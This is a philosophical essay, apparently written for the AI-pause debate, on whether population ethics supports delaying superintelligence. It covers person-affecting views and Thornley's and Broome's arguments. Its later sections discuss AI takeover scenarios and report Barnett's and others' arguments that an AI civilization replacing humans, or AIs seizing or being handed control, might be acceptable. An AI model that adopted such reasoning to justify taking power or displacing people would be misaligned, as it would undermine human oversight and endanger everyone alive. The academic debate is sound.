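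Thomas applies his theories to an example about humanity's future. The status quo will probably lead to a great future, with 10²⁰ lives that are all well worth living. But there are equal, small risks of an extinct future with no more people and a drab future with as many people as the great one, whose lives are on average barely worth living and in some cases miserable. For the same sacrifice by people alive today, we could replace either the extinct future or the drab one with a great future. Thomas assumes that either effort would be worth the sacrifice on the total view, and that the expected misery in the drab future is greater than the sacrifice.

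| Theory | Do nothing | Remove the extinction risk | Remove the risk of a drab future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Wrong | Permitted | Permitted |
| Narrow and soft | Wrong | Permitted | Permitted |
| Wide and soft | Wrong | Permitted | Permitted |
| Narrow and hard | Wrong | Wrong | Required |
| Wide and hard | Wrong | Wrong | Required |

Thomas expected his theories to give little support to removing the extinction risk, and he thinks it would be hard to change the example so that any of them required it. He was more surprised that all four reject doing nothing, even the narrow and soft theory, which is the most permissive. That result depends on the misery in the drab future. He also mentions another version of the narrow and hard theory, on which we should do nothing, but he tentatively rejects it.

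In his example, extinction does not shorten the life of anyone now alive. But a superintelligence that caused extinction would kill eight billion people, so even a hard theory can support a pause that lowers this risk, for their sake. A pause might also lower the risk of a terrible future. Suppose an early launch carries a 1% chance of a future in which a trillion people live at level −50, which amounts to ten billion miserable lives in expectation. A ten-year pause that halved this chance would prevent five billion of those expected lives, about eight times the 620 million people who would die during the pause. Thomas thinks that under many theories, people alive today would have to make sacrifices to reduce the number and severity of bad future lives.

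### Suffering as a reason to wait

Writers on AI use the term *suffering risk*, or s-risk, for the danger of suffering on a vast scale. A dictator who controlled superintelligence might cause such suffering, and so might an AI that kept people alive in terrible conditions for its own purposes. AI systems might also be among the victims, if they can suffer.

In Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing, the worst result of a launch is death, so civilization has less to lose by launching when its prospects are worse.

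In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter whose values focus on suffering agreed that civilization was doing badly. The commenter could see why this might lead others to favour a risky launch, but thought it made a launch even less appealing, because a badly run civilization is more likely to build something terrible. The commenter thought a civilization shouldn't launch superintelligence at all unless it had enough coordination and at least a good plan. The commenter also saw no need to rush for the sake of the long-term future, since humanity would probably rebuild after a catastrophe and a totalitarian regime without superintelligence would probably collapse eventually, but wasn't confident of either prediction.

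The reply is persuasive only if a launch would increase expected suffering. Some people will also have miserable lives without a launch. About 130 million children are born each year, and if 1% of them have lives that are not worth living, a ten-year pause adds about 13 million miserable lives that a successful launch might have prevented. That is a serious harm, though much smaller than the five billion in the example above. Someone who thought superintelligence was likely to end severe pain and very unlikely to spread it could accept the asymmetry and favour acceleration.

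Nobody can estimate these probabilities with much confidence. Kruus argues in *Axiological Cluelessness* that we may be largely or even completely ignorant about whether the long-term future is good on balance. On the strongest version of this claim, reducing existential risk does less good for the money than certain global health charities. Such ignorance weakens the case for merely keeping humanity going more than the case for research that would make a terrible future less likely, because that research would be valuable whether or not the average future is good.

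### Does the asymmetry make extinction too attractive?

The most serious objection to the strict asymmetry is that it implies we should choose extinction in cases like the trillion-person example. Some defenders reply that when we imagine the end of humanity, we may be reacting to murder, the loss of other species or the destruction of great art, which are irrelevant to whether creating happy people is good. Knutsson (2015) credits this reply to the philosopher Christopher Meacham.

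The reply is reasonable, but Parfit's example involves no killing and doesn't require other species to suffer. In it, people choose to live for a thousand years and have no children. If even a few of their descendants would have been miserable, a strict asymmetry implies that we have a reason to welcome the end of humanity, and that no amount of happiness among the other descendants counts against that reason. Many people who feel no duty to have children would find that hard to accept.

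But concluding that extinction is always the worst outcome would be an overreaction. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025) points out that, if it were, extinction would be bad even where survival makes things much worse for many people. A legislature that held this view would have to prefer a future of almost universal torment to an empty one.

Other defenders look for value in humanity's survival apart from the welfare of future people. Frick argues that the asymmetry is compatible with a moral concern for humanity's long-term survival. Thomas is sympathetic to such considerations but warns that they would have to be very strong to outweigh the complaints of potentially trillions of miserable people if the happy ones counted for nothing. Letting happy lives offset miserable ones deals with the problem more directly.

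*The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) shows that some plausible principles together imply that there is a depth of suffering no amount of well-being can offset. If so, a future that contained such suffering could be worse than an empty one, however many happy people lived in it. We could try to avoid this conclusion by rejecting one of the principles, but each has some appeal.

Even someone who accepts the strict asymmetry has little reason to hope that a dangerous AI would wipe us out. That outcome would kill everyone alive today, and launching the AI might not leave the future empty, because an AI that nobody can control could create suffering or keep people alive in misery.

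## Can a moral theory consistently leave possible people out?

Person-affecting views disagree about whether we have reason not to create miserable people, but they agree that, other things equal, nobody has to create a happy person. This seems obvious when a couple decides not to have a child, but it is harder to maintain when the same child could live at several levels of welfare, or when one choice follows another. Several philosophers think every version of the idea fails in such cases. If they are right, a legislator can't ignore the people of 2040 and later merely because they might never exist.

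### The same person at two levels

The girl who might be born in 2040 could live at welfare level 60, live at level 40 or never exist. If her life would affect nobody else and adding her is neutral, a world with her seems exactly as good as a world without her. A world where she lives at 60 would then be as good as one without her, and so would a world where she lives at 40, which makes those two worlds equally good. But the same people exist in both, and she is 20 better off in one of them. Broome (2005) concludes in *Should We Value Population?* that if neutral means equally good, adding a person can be neutral at no more than one level of welfare.

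We might try to avoid this by comparing two outcomes only for the people who exist in both. Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, shows where that leads, with a couple who have one child and could have a second:

| Outcome | Each parent | First child | Second child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal children | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Only child | 4 | 5 | Never born |
| Equal children | 4 | 4 | 4 |

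"Unequal children" beats "only child", because the first child has 6 instead of 5. "Only child" beats "equal children", because the first child has 5 instead of 4. But "equal children" beats "unequal children", since the same four people have a larger total (16 instead of 15) and share it equally. Each outcome is worse than one of the others, so the three can't be ranked from best to worst.

### Greedy neutrality

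Two options can be neither better nor worse than each other without being equally good. Broome borrows an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French. Neither choice seems better, but they don't seem equal either, since a slight improvement to one wouldn't make it the better choice. If adding the girl is neutral in this looser sense, her life at 60 can be better than her life at 40 while neither is better or worse than her absence.

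This removes the contradiction but creates a new difficulty:

| World | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | Never born |
| B | 80 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 60 |

B is not worse than A, because it only adds the woman, and adding her is neutral. C is better than B, because the woman gains 40, the man loses only 20, and they end up equal. So C is not worse than A. Yet the only differences between A and C are that the man has lost 20 and the woman exists. A loss plus something neutral should still be a loss, but here the neutral addition has cancelled it. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy.

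Greedy neutrality can cancel very large losses. Broome's *Climate Change and Population Ethics* cites an estimate that climate change could kill about seven million people a year by 2100. Climate change will also make the future population larger or smaller. If such changes are neutral in the greedy sense, they will probably cancel the badness of the deaths, and we would have to say that climate change isn't bad. Broome considers this absurd and gives up neutrality about value.

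The same thing happens with a fatal AI launch. Suppose that a trillion people would live at level 50 if humanity survived, that the launch would take 50 units from each of the eight billion people alive, and that adding anyone at a level between 0 and 100 is neutral. The standard theory of this kind measures each life by how far it is above or below a chosen level in the neutral range. One outcome is better than another only if its total is higher for every level we could choose. At level 0, the total for survival is 50,400 billion units higher than for extinction. At level 100, each future life counts as minus 50, and the total for survival is 49,600 billion units lower. So on this theory survival is not better than extinction, even though extinction kills eight billion people.

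Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, replies that we can defend the intuition if we interpret it correctly. Greediness is not a contradiction, and someone could accept that outcomes with very different populations can't be ranked. But most people who hold person-affecting views want to say that extinction would be worse because of the people it killed, and they can't say this if the neutral range is wide.

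Broome's argument also leaves open that a couple might make the world better by having a child, yet do nothing wrong by not having one. Thornley defines person-affecting views only in terms of what we must and may do, so the argument doesn't refute them.

### A third option for Amy and Bobby

Thornley aims to refute these views too. His argument returns to Amy, who could have a life barely worth living, and Bobby, who could have a wonderful one. A narrow view permits us to create either. Thornley then adds the option of creating both with mediocre lives:

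| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | Never born |
| Bobby alone | Never born | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

If a narrow view still permits "Amy alone", it permits us to leave Amy at 1 when we could have raised her to 10 by also creating Bobby, who would be glad to be alive. A defender might say that "both" harms Bobby, because he gets 10 when he could have had 100. Thornley replies that this is harm only in a technical sense. If you give a stranger £10 when you could have given him £11, you leave him worse off than he could have been, but you don't harm him in the ordinary sense. In any case, Bobby's shortfall is a reason to choose "Bobby alone", not "Amy alone", in which he never lives.

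Permitting "both" is no better. Choosing it over "Bobby alone" lowers Bobby's welfare by 90 in order to create Amy with a mediocre life. Even the total view, which critics often say would make some people worse off to create others, forbids this choice because it lowers total welfare from 100 to 20.

That leaves "Bobby alone" as the only permissible choice. But a narrow view permits "Amy alone" when "both" is not available. So adding an option we must not choose would make a previously permissible option wrong. Thornley compares this to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie rather than blueberry. When the waiter then said there was also cherry, Morgenbesser switched to blueberry.

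Legislators could exploit this. Suppose it would be permissible to pass either of two AI bills. An opponent of one could make it wrong to pass by proposing a third bill that would itself be wrong to vote for. It would be odd if our duties to future generations depended on such proposals.

### Two levers

Wide views avoid this problem because they require "Bobby alone" from the start. Thornley tests them with two levers. Pulling the first creates Amy at level 1. Bobby will be born at level 100 unless we pull the second. If the levers are tied together, we can only pull both or neither. Pulling both is wrong on a wide view because it creates Amy instead of Bobby.

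Now cut the rope. We decide about the first lever, and only afterwards about the second. Thornley makes three assumptions:

1. If pulling both levers is wrong with the rope, it is wrong without it.
2. Pulling the first lever is not wrong.
3. Whether pulling the second lever is wrong doesn't depend on what we did with the first.

The first two assumptions imply that once we have created Amy, we must not prevent Bobby's birth. The third implies that we must not prevent it even if we never created Amy. We would then have a duty to create a happy person, which contradicts every person-affecting view. Anyone who holds a wide view must therefore reject one of the assumptions.

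Rejecting the first implies that we may do in two steps what we may not do in one, even though the presence of a rope makes no difference to Amy or Bobby. Rejecting the second implies that it is wrong to give Amy a good life even if we could still create Bobby later. This would be wrong even if Amy's level were 99. Parents would also have to wait to have children until they could give a child the best life they would ever be able to give.

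If we reject the third, our duties depend on our history. To advise a friend on whether to have a child, you would first need to know what they had chosen before. If they have an earlier child whose life was worse than the new child's would be, they must have the new child. If they once decided against a child who would have been happier, they must not have this one, however wonderful its life would be. Likewise, a government might have to ensure that a happy generation exists in 2100 because an earlier government produced a less happy one in 2050, even if the later decision affected nobody in the earlier generation.

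### When one person becomes two

Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* challenges the main attraction of these views, which is that they avoid the total view's excessive demands. Suppose surgeons could divide Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body. Without the operation, she lives a life worth 80. With it, her life before the split is worth 70, and then Lefty and Righty, who both remember being Anna, live lives worth 100 each.

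If Lefty and Righty are merely possible people, their happiness gives us no reason to operate, and some person-affecting views forbid the operation. Yet the operation seems better for Anna. If only Lefty survived, Anna would in effect go on to have another excellent life, and it is hard to see how that could become a misfortune if Righty survived too.

If their welfare counts the way Anna's would, the total view's problems return. We might have to split happy people into vast numbers of successors whose lives are barely worth living. If future people reproduced by splitting, the present generation might have to give up nearly everything to raise future people's chance of existing by less than one in a million.

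This argument is weaker than the lever argument, because our judgments about brain division are less reliable than our judgments about having children. A defender can also blame the second set of results on adding up welfare, or on the requirement that we always do what is best. But Thornley's main point still holds, because a defender of the total view can blame the same assumptions.

### What defenders can say

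Defenders of leaving possible people out often accept that whether we may choose something depends on what else we could choose. One of Broome's examples supports them. A couple may have a child at wellbeing level 1 if the alternative is no child, but not if they could just as easily give her a life at level 2. In *Acts and Outcomes*, Parfit (1996) notes that an act consequentialist, who judges acts only by their outcomes, would reject this kind of dependence, but others need not. In *Is a person-affecting solution to the nonidentity problem impossible?*, Roberts (2017) defends the similar claim that whether one outcome is worse than another may depend on a third.

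In the couple's case, though, they may choose the new option, and it is better for their child. Morgenbesser's cherry pie is more puzzling because nobody may choose it. Defenders can still explain it by counting complaints. Once "both" is available, Amy could complain about "Amy alone", since she could have had 10, and Bobby could complain about "both", since he could have had 100. Only "Bobby alone" leaves nobody with a complaint.

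The defender would find no contradiction here, but Thornley asks for whose sake we must switch from Amy to Bobby. It can't be for Amy's sake, because if we switch, she never lives.

 

Counting complaints also creates a problem. Someone a few weeks pregnant with twins could end the pregnancy or raise both children. However the parent divides time and money, one twin can say that a different division would have been better for them. Ending the pregnancy leaves nobody to complain, so a view that counts such complaints but gives no credit for happy lives implies that having twins is wrong.

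Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* offers the most developed theory of this kind. He pairs everyone already alive with themselves across outcomes, then pairs as many of the others as possible in the way that minimizes harm. We must then choose the option with the least total harm. Suppose a 14-year-old girl could have a child at welfare level 5 now or a different child at level 10 later. Meacham treats the two children as one person for moral purposes, so having a child now does 5 units of harm and she should wait.

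The matching solves the twins problem when the two divisions are mirror images, because Meacham can pair the luckier twin in one with the luckier twin in the other. It fails when the distributions differ. Suppose we can create nobody, two people at levels 5 and 10, or two people at levels 6 and 9. The person at 5 is matched with the person at 6, and the person at 9 with the person at 10. Whichever pair we create, one person is 1 below their match, so Meacham's theory requires us to create nobody. He accepts this, and suggests that we resist it only because we assume that an option stays permissible when others become available.

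Because of this result, Meacham's rule can require extinction even when everyone would have a good life if humanity survived. Suppose humanity could survive under either of two plans. In one, a trillion future people all live at level 50. In the other, half live at 40 and half at 60. Under each plan, 500 billion people are 10 below their match in the other, which makes 5,000 billion units of harm. Killing the eight billion people alive today would harm each of them by 50, for a total of 400 billion, so the rule would require extinction. Meacham could add a separate rule against killing, but an empty future would still count as less harmful than either plan.

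Defenders of wide views can instead say that someone who knows both lever choices are coming should plan them together, while someone who discovers the second lever later has merely been unlucky. This is sensible for a couple planning a family but less convincing for legislatures that decide fifty years apart, since the later one can't change what the earlier one did.

### People who begin to count during a pause

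Presentism has a simpler problem, which is that the set of people who count keeps changing. A ten-year pause would change it considerably. Of the eight billion people alive in 2027, about 7.4 billion would still be alive in 2037, along with roughly 1.3 billion children born since the vote. Suppose the launch risk would be 15% in 2037 and 6% in 2047. Suppose also that the older group has a 10% chance of dying during the extra decade and that, for simplicity, none of the children would die. The table gives the expected number of people who would live to see a successful launch:

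| Who counts | Launch in 2037 | Launch in 2047 |
|---|---|---|
| People alive in 2027 | 6.29 billion | 6.26 billion |
| People alive in 2037 | 7.40 billion | 7.48 billion |

To maximize this number, a presentist legislature in 2027 should plan to end the pause after ten years, but one in 2037 should extend it. Nobody has learned anything new about AI in the meantime, and the first legislature could have predicted every figure in the table.

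The legislature might therefore try to stop its successor from extending the pause. If it can't, it may do something worse and launch immediately. Suppose a launch in 2027 would carry a 21.5% risk, so that 6.28 billion people would survive it in expectation. The legislature would prefer to launch in 2037, but it knows that its successor will wait until 2047, which is worse for the people it counts than launching in 2027. So it launches in 2027, at the highest risk of the three dates. The differences are small in this example, but the reasoning doesn't depend on their size.

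Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, proves a similar result for the view that only actual people count, meaning those who exist now or will exist. Suppose you can create Alice alone at level 2, or move to a second choice between Alice at 1 with Bob at 7 and Alice alone at 3. At the second choice, you would create both Alice and Bob, because Bob would then be an actual person and the total would be 8 rather than 3. Foreseeing this, and counting only Alice, you stop at the first choice and leave her at 2, even though you could have had the same population with Alice at 3.

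A presentist can reply that people give special weight to their own community, and that communities change. Broome answers that an unborn child is not like a foreigner whose interests count for less, because a child who is never conceived has no interest in being born. He also returns to the couple with one child. On the presentist view, before conceiving a second they should aim for the unequal outcome, which is better for the first child, but as soon as they conceive they should aim for the equal one. It seems implausible that their aims should reverse at conception when they knew all along that the second child was coming.

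The presentist could avoid the reversal by counting everyone who will be alive when the pause ends, but this would abandon presentism, because most of the children born after the vote are merely possible people when it takes place.

### Painless infertility

These arguments show that it is hard to leave possible people out consistently, but not that extinction would be bad for any reason beyond its effects on the living. One test of that further claim is a hypothetical virus that makes everyone permanently infertile but causes no pain and shortens nobody's life. Most people would think this terrible, partly because many of the living want children and the last generation would grow old with nobody to look after them.

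We can remove this complication by supposing that the only way to stop the virus is a period of hardship that would be exactly as bad for each living person as infertility would. Afterwards humanity would recover, and billions of people would have wonderful lives. Everyone now alive would be equally well off either way, yet it seems clearly better to choose the hardship. If only effects on existing people matter, neither option is better.

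Thornley's fission paper mentions a harsher version, in which future generations will exist only if you scratch your finger. On a hard person-affecting view, happy new lives can never justify a cost to existing people. If we consider only welfare, this view forbids you to scratch your finger, while a soft view permits it but doesn't require it.

Even when the hardship is equal, someone might choose it to preserve humanity, its languages and its science, rather than because future people would be happy. We can separate these motives by imagining that the later generations would keep up the libraries but have lives worth nothing to themselves. If the hardship then seems much less worthwhile, the happiness of possible people was at least part of the reason for choosing it.

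Broome notes that many people who find neutrality attractive also think extinction would be very bad. He takes this conflict to show that we shouldn't accept either intuition without question. How much reason someone has to support an AI pause with serious drawbacks for the sake of future generations depends on how much hardship they would accept to prevent extinction through painless infertility. They have little reason if they would accept only a scratched finger, but a strong one if they would give up ten years of life.

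### No theory keeps everything

The total view easily resolves the case of Amy, Bobby and the levers. It favours "Bobby alone" among the three options, and when the levers are separate it favours creating both people. But it has problems that person-affecting views mostly avoid. Besides implying the repugnant conclusion, it can require everyone alive to give up a wonderful life for one barely worth living so that enough other people can also have lives barely worth living.

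The total view can also put a remote chance of saving future lives above helping people in urgent need. In Thornley's fission paper, a donation of $4,500 could either save a child from malaria or, if spent on preventing nuclear war, raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If enough future lives are at stake, the total view implies that it is better to let the child die.

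Broome's alternative is a single neutral level above which new lives are good and below which they are bad. If the level is low, existing people should make sacrifices to create moderately happy strangers, and if it is high, they should make sacrifices to prevent such strangers from existing. In 1996 Broome thought these problems were enough to show that no such level could exist, but by 2005 he had concluded that the alternatives were worse.

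Some of these costs are unavoidable. Yew-Kwang Ng, Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson, and Gustaf Arrhenius have proved impossibility theorems, which show that no theory can satisfy every condition on a list of attractive ones. Meacham gives a simple proof of this kind, with populations like those Parfit used to show how hard the repugnant conclusion is to avoid:

| Population | Who exists |
|---|---|
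| Small | 10 people at level 10 |
| Mixed | 10 people at level 10 and 10 at level 5 |
| Large | 20 people at level 9 |

Three judgments seem natural. Between Small and Mixed, we may choose either. We must choose Large over Mixed, and Small over Large. Suppose that all three options are available and that our judgments about each pair still hold. Mixed is wrong because we could choose Large. Small and Mixed are either both permissible or both wrong, so Small is wrong too. Large is wrong because we could choose Small. Every option is then wrong, which can't be right if some option must always be permissible.

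The total view avoids the inconsistency by rejecting the third judgment, since Large contains 180 units of welfare and Small only 100. Meacham accepts all three judgments but denies that they still hold when another option is available. When all three populations are available, his theory requires choosing Small, which does no harm, while choosing Mixed does 40 units of harm and choosing Large does 10. He argues that the impossibility theorems don't threaten his view because they assume that we can rank outcomes without knowing which others are available.

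The theorems therefore don't favour either side, but they mean that one implausible implication isn't enough to refute a theory. This weakens Thornley's case somewhat, because each part of his dilemma ends in an implausible verdict, not a contradiction. His case is still strong, because it covers every view that fits his definition and because the verdicts about levers and past children seem to have nothing to do with anyone's welfare.

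### What this would add to the case against extinction

If Thornley is right, we sometimes have a duty to create happy people when nothing else is at stake. He infers that individuals and governments should do more to reduce the risk of extinction this century.

The inference is plausible, but the dilemma alone doesn't establish it. Some of the theories that would remain, such as the view that we should maximize average welfare, don't consistently favor survival. More importantly, a duty that applies when nothing else is at stake may be weak when something is. We might be required to scratch a finger so that future generations can exist, but not to give up decades of life. Thornley grants in the fission paper that rejecting person-affecting views doesn't commit us to choosing the nuclear charity over the malaria charity.

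EJT (2024) writes in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* that the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and time, probably spends far too much on existential risk if these views are true and far too little if they are false. The first claim is doubtful about AI, because people who expect superintelligence within their lifetimes have reason to fear it for their own sakes.

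The result matters most to the legislature when a pause would do little for people already alive, for example if waiting ten years would cut the risk of extinction only from 2% to 1.9%. That pause is very hard to justify if possible people give us no reason to ensure that they exist. If Thornley is right, they do give us a reason, but his argument doesn't establish how many deaths during the pause that reason could outweigh.

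## If AI systems replaced humans, would their lives count instead?

If possible happy people count, they need not be human. An AI that killed everyone might later build its own civilization. Matthew Barnett, who supports acceleration, argues that this possibility undermines the total view's case for an AI pause.

### What an asteroid would destroy and an AI might not

Barnett made the argument in 2025 and returned to it in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. It has five steps:

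1. The standard case for delay, which follows Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", holds that extinction would destroy nearly all future value, while a delay would lose very little of it.
2. That is true of a huge asteroid, which would kill everyone and leave no civilization to settle the stars.
3. An AI able to kill everyone would presumably outlast us, and could settle the stars itself.
4. On an impartial total view, a happy life has the same value whether the mind runs on neurons or on silicon.
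5. So people who hold that view can't assume that the value of the future would disappear along with humanity.

Barnett calls this outcome a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people it killed, but he thinks we should weigh that danger against the deaths that faster medical progress could prevent. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one.

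He grants that a utilitarian could consistently support delay by showing that AI successors would lack consciousness or suffer terribly. But he complains that supporters of a pause seldom argue for either claim, and he suspects that many of them simply want the future to belong to humans.

The third step could fail. An AI that killed everyone with an engineered virus might still depend on power stations and chip factories that nobody was left to run. A superintelligence would presumably plan for this, but a less capable system that caused extinction by accident might not.

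### Who counts as human?

People who agree that we must prevent human extinction may have different events in mind. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, points out that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological. On these definitions, an AI could kill every person alive without causing human extinction:

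| What happens | *Homo sapiens* only | Greaves and MacAskill | Bostrom, as Torres reads him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and the AI soon breaks down | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |
| Everyone dies and an AI without moral status carries on | Extinction | Extinction | Survival |
| Everyone dies and AI descendants with our moral status carry on | Extinction | Survival | Survival |
| People freely choose to have digital children instead of biological ones | Extinction | Survival | Survival |

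The last row shows why someone might want a broad definition. If our descendants gradually and willingly became something else, it would be odd to treat that as the same kind of outcome as extinction by an asteroid strike. But the same definition covers the third row, in which the AI has killed eight billion people. Torres compares that case to genocide rather than to omnicide, the killing of everyone.

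We can't decide which of these outcomes to prevent by choosing a definition. A takeover by an AI that felt nothing could be an existential catastrophe even if we called the AI human. On the total view, the choice depends on how much welfare the successors would have.

### Dying out and being gone

Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and sorts views about extinction by what they find bad or good in each. On an *equivalence view*, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in dying out. On a *further-loss view*, the absence of humanity afterwards is also bad. On a *pro-extinctionist view*, that absence is better than our continued existence. The three views give different verdicts on a superintelligence that ended humanity and had no moral value of its own:

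| View | The AI persuades everyone to stop having children | The AI kills everyone violently |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad, if the persuasion is honest | Very bad, because of the suffering and the deaths |
| Further-loss | Very bad | Very bad, for the same reasons and because of what is lost afterwards |
| Pro-extinctionist | Very good, on most versions | The killing is very bad, but the world is better once it is over |

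Equivalence theorists would disagree about whether it would be bad if the AI killed everyone instantly and painlessly. Those who follow Epicurus in thinking that death does not harm the person who dies might see nothing bad in it, while the others would still say it harmed eight billion people.

The total view is a further-loss view, and so are views on which extinction is bad because it would end art and science. Most person-affecting views are equivalence views, since they imply that the absence of happy people wrongs nobody.

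Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and still wants to prevent extinction. A catastrophe that killed everyone would have the largest possible number of victims. It might also cause a kind of despair that other disasters don't, since people usually comfort each other with the thought that life will go on. So an equivalence theorist who believed superintelligence was likely to kill everyone could support a pause without giving any weight to future generations, though Torres doubts the threat is real.

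People who hold further-loss views disagree about how bad it would be if successors with good lives replaced us. Someone who thinks happy AIs would make up for everything lost would agree with the equivalence theorist that the killing was the only bad thing about a takeover. Someone who thinks the AIs would be an improvement on us wants humanity to survive, in a broad sense of "humanity" that includes successors. Torres notes that this view may count as pro-extinctionist if "humanity" means only our species.

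### Would the successors be conscious?

If AI successors felt nothing, their civilization would contain no happiness. *The importance of getting digital consciousness right* warns that the easiest ways to build systems that seem conscious may not produce consciousness. The future might then look vibrant from the outside but consist mostly of "zombie" systems, and most of the welfare it could have contained would never exist. Barnett says supporters of a pause rarely make this kind of argument.

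Recent assessments of today's systems have not settled the matter. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 perspectives on consciousness with expert judgments about 206 possible signs of it. The paper found that the evidence was against the large language models of 2024 being conscious, but not decisively. The evidence against ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, was much stronger, while the evidence on chickens strongly favoured consciousness.

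Some theories tie consciousness to the computations a system performs, while others tie it to the physical structure that performs them or to having a living body. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) show that the estimated probability that current language models can be conscious runs from below 1% to about 80%, depending on how much someone trusts each kind of theory and how they read the evidence. These figures illustrate how sensitive the answer is to assumptions and are not a measured range.

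Barnett's argument concerns superintelligence, which may be more likely to be conscious than any current model. Chandaria and colleagues note that many proposed signs of consciousness overlap with features that general intelligence requires, so on some theories more capable systems are more likely to be conscious. Barnett finds it hard to believe that minds as complex as ours would have no inner experience. He is drawn to functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of.

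But consciousness may also depend on how engineers choose to build AI. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues for building AI that is provably not conscious. Such systems could not suffer, so nobody would have to worry about mistreating them. If one of them killed us, though, it would be a poor successor, because the future would contain no more conscious experience than if an asteroid had killed us.

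Barnett also thinks that AI systems could matter because of their preferences, whether or not they are conscious. He points out that the usual arguments that AI is dangerous already assume it will have goals, so people who fear AI can hardly deny that it will want things. The reply is that a system can be dangerous because it pursues goals, even if failing to achieve them isn't bad for it, just as a chess program pursues checkmate but isn't harmed by losing.

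Some philosophers take seriously the idea that beings without consciousness could matter morally. Mogensen argued in an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, that consciousness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for moral consideration, though he still thinks we should remain committed to humanity's survival. *Artificial Persons* (2026) proposes that personhood is a better basis than sentience for the moral standing of AI systems. If so, that would affect how we should treat existing AI persons, but it would not follow that creating more of them makes the world better, just as the rights of living humans don't imply a duty to have children.

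### What would they do with the future?

Conscious successors might still use the future badly. In the discussion of Barnett's earlier essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, one critic argued that nearly all the value in the future would come from agents trying to create it, and very little from ordinary economic activity. A data centre full of AIs designing computer chips might contain some happiness by accident, but the same machines could probably support far more if someone used them to run minds whose lives were as good as possible.

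Barnett replies that humans aren't trying to maximize welfare either. AI systems learn from human writing, so they will probably understand our moral concepts, and he thinks they could care about welfare more than we do. The critic needs a reason to expect humans would do better.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) roughly estimates that a future guided by a reasonable compromise among moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future, and that an unguided future would have less than a tenth of that, or under 1% of the best. The blogger wants AIs to make most important decisions eventually, but only after they have proved themselves on less important tasks, such as running a company, and there is strong evidence that they have no hidden aims and can reason well about ethics.

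An AI that seized power before anyone had tested it would be unlikely to meet these conditions. But Bentham's Bulldog expects that a future run by humans in the usual way would also be unguided. On this view, a pause is valuable mainly because it gives people time to improve the AIs that will one day be in charge. A pause that left humans in control forever might waste nearly as much of the future as a takeover.

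Another critic similarly told Barnett that even someone who would welcome an AI civilization should want to learn which traits make AIs cooperative, and to avoid creating the first AIs during a struggle between rivals. Barnett answered that people might instead spend the extra time making AIs obedient to human interests, and that enforcing a pause would require surveillance and coercion. He conceded that a short pause might bring some benefits if it were guaranteed to improve AI systems and had no other downsides.

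### Not knowing is not the same as a tie

Barnett says that an AI civilization could be far better or far worse than a human one, and that we should suspend judgment. But we can be unsure which future would be better without expecting them to be equally good.

Let v be the expected value of the AI civilization as a share of the value of the future that humans would otherwise have led. An empty future has a v of 0, and an equally good one has a v of 1. If misery outweighs happiness, v is negative. On the total view, a pause of D years that lowers the chance of a takeover by p is then worthwhile if

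p × (1 − v) × L > D,

where L is the expected length in years of the good future. If v is 0, this is the same test as for ordinary extinction.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the successors would feel nothing, a 40% chance that their civilization would be as good as ours, and a 10% chance that it would be as bad as ours would be good. Then v = 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the pause keeps 70% of its original value. If the future would last a billion years, reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of seven million years instead of ten million. Even if v were 0.99, the reduction would be worth a delay of 100,000 years.

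So if the stakes are that large, then on the total view the interests of people alive today decide the matter only if the two futures are almost equally good. In the example, a ten-year pause fails the test only if v is above 0.999999.

But v could be above 1, in which case the total view favours a takeover. Carl Shulman and Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds could gain far more welfare than humans from the same resources. A 10% chance of a civilization ten times as good as ours would by itself bring v up to 1. The total view could therefore require us to let an AI kill everyone, which many people will take as a reason to reject it. A defender can reply that humans could also create happy digital minds, without killing anyone. The efficiency of such minds favours a takeover only if humans would refuse to create them.

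A better objection from Barnett is that AI may end up in control whatever we do. If a pause only delayed a takeover from 2027 to 2100, it would add 73 years of human history and leave the next billion years unchanged. To pass the test, a pause has to permanently lower the chance that bad successors inherit the future, or improve whatever successors we do have.

Uncertainty about v is also a reason to wait, because developers could still launch after a ten-year wait but could not undo a takeover. If researchers could use that time to find out whether AI systems are conscious and what makes their lives go well, an impartial utilitarian should want to know before risking a takeover.

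Ten years of research might make AI systems more cooperative without revealing whether they feel anything. According to *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, anyone who applies a theory of consciousness to a language model has to make controversial choices that leave the question little clearer. Surprising claims about how language models work also often fail to replicate in newer models.

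### Preferring our own kind

Many people would mind being replaced even by AIs who were certain to be happy. Barnett regards this as a bias in favour of our species, and compares it to the attitude of a nationalist who cares more about the nation's survival than about the people in it. Every generation dies and leaves the world to people who don't share all its values. Apart from the killing of humans, he isn't convinced that leaving the world to AIs would be much worse.

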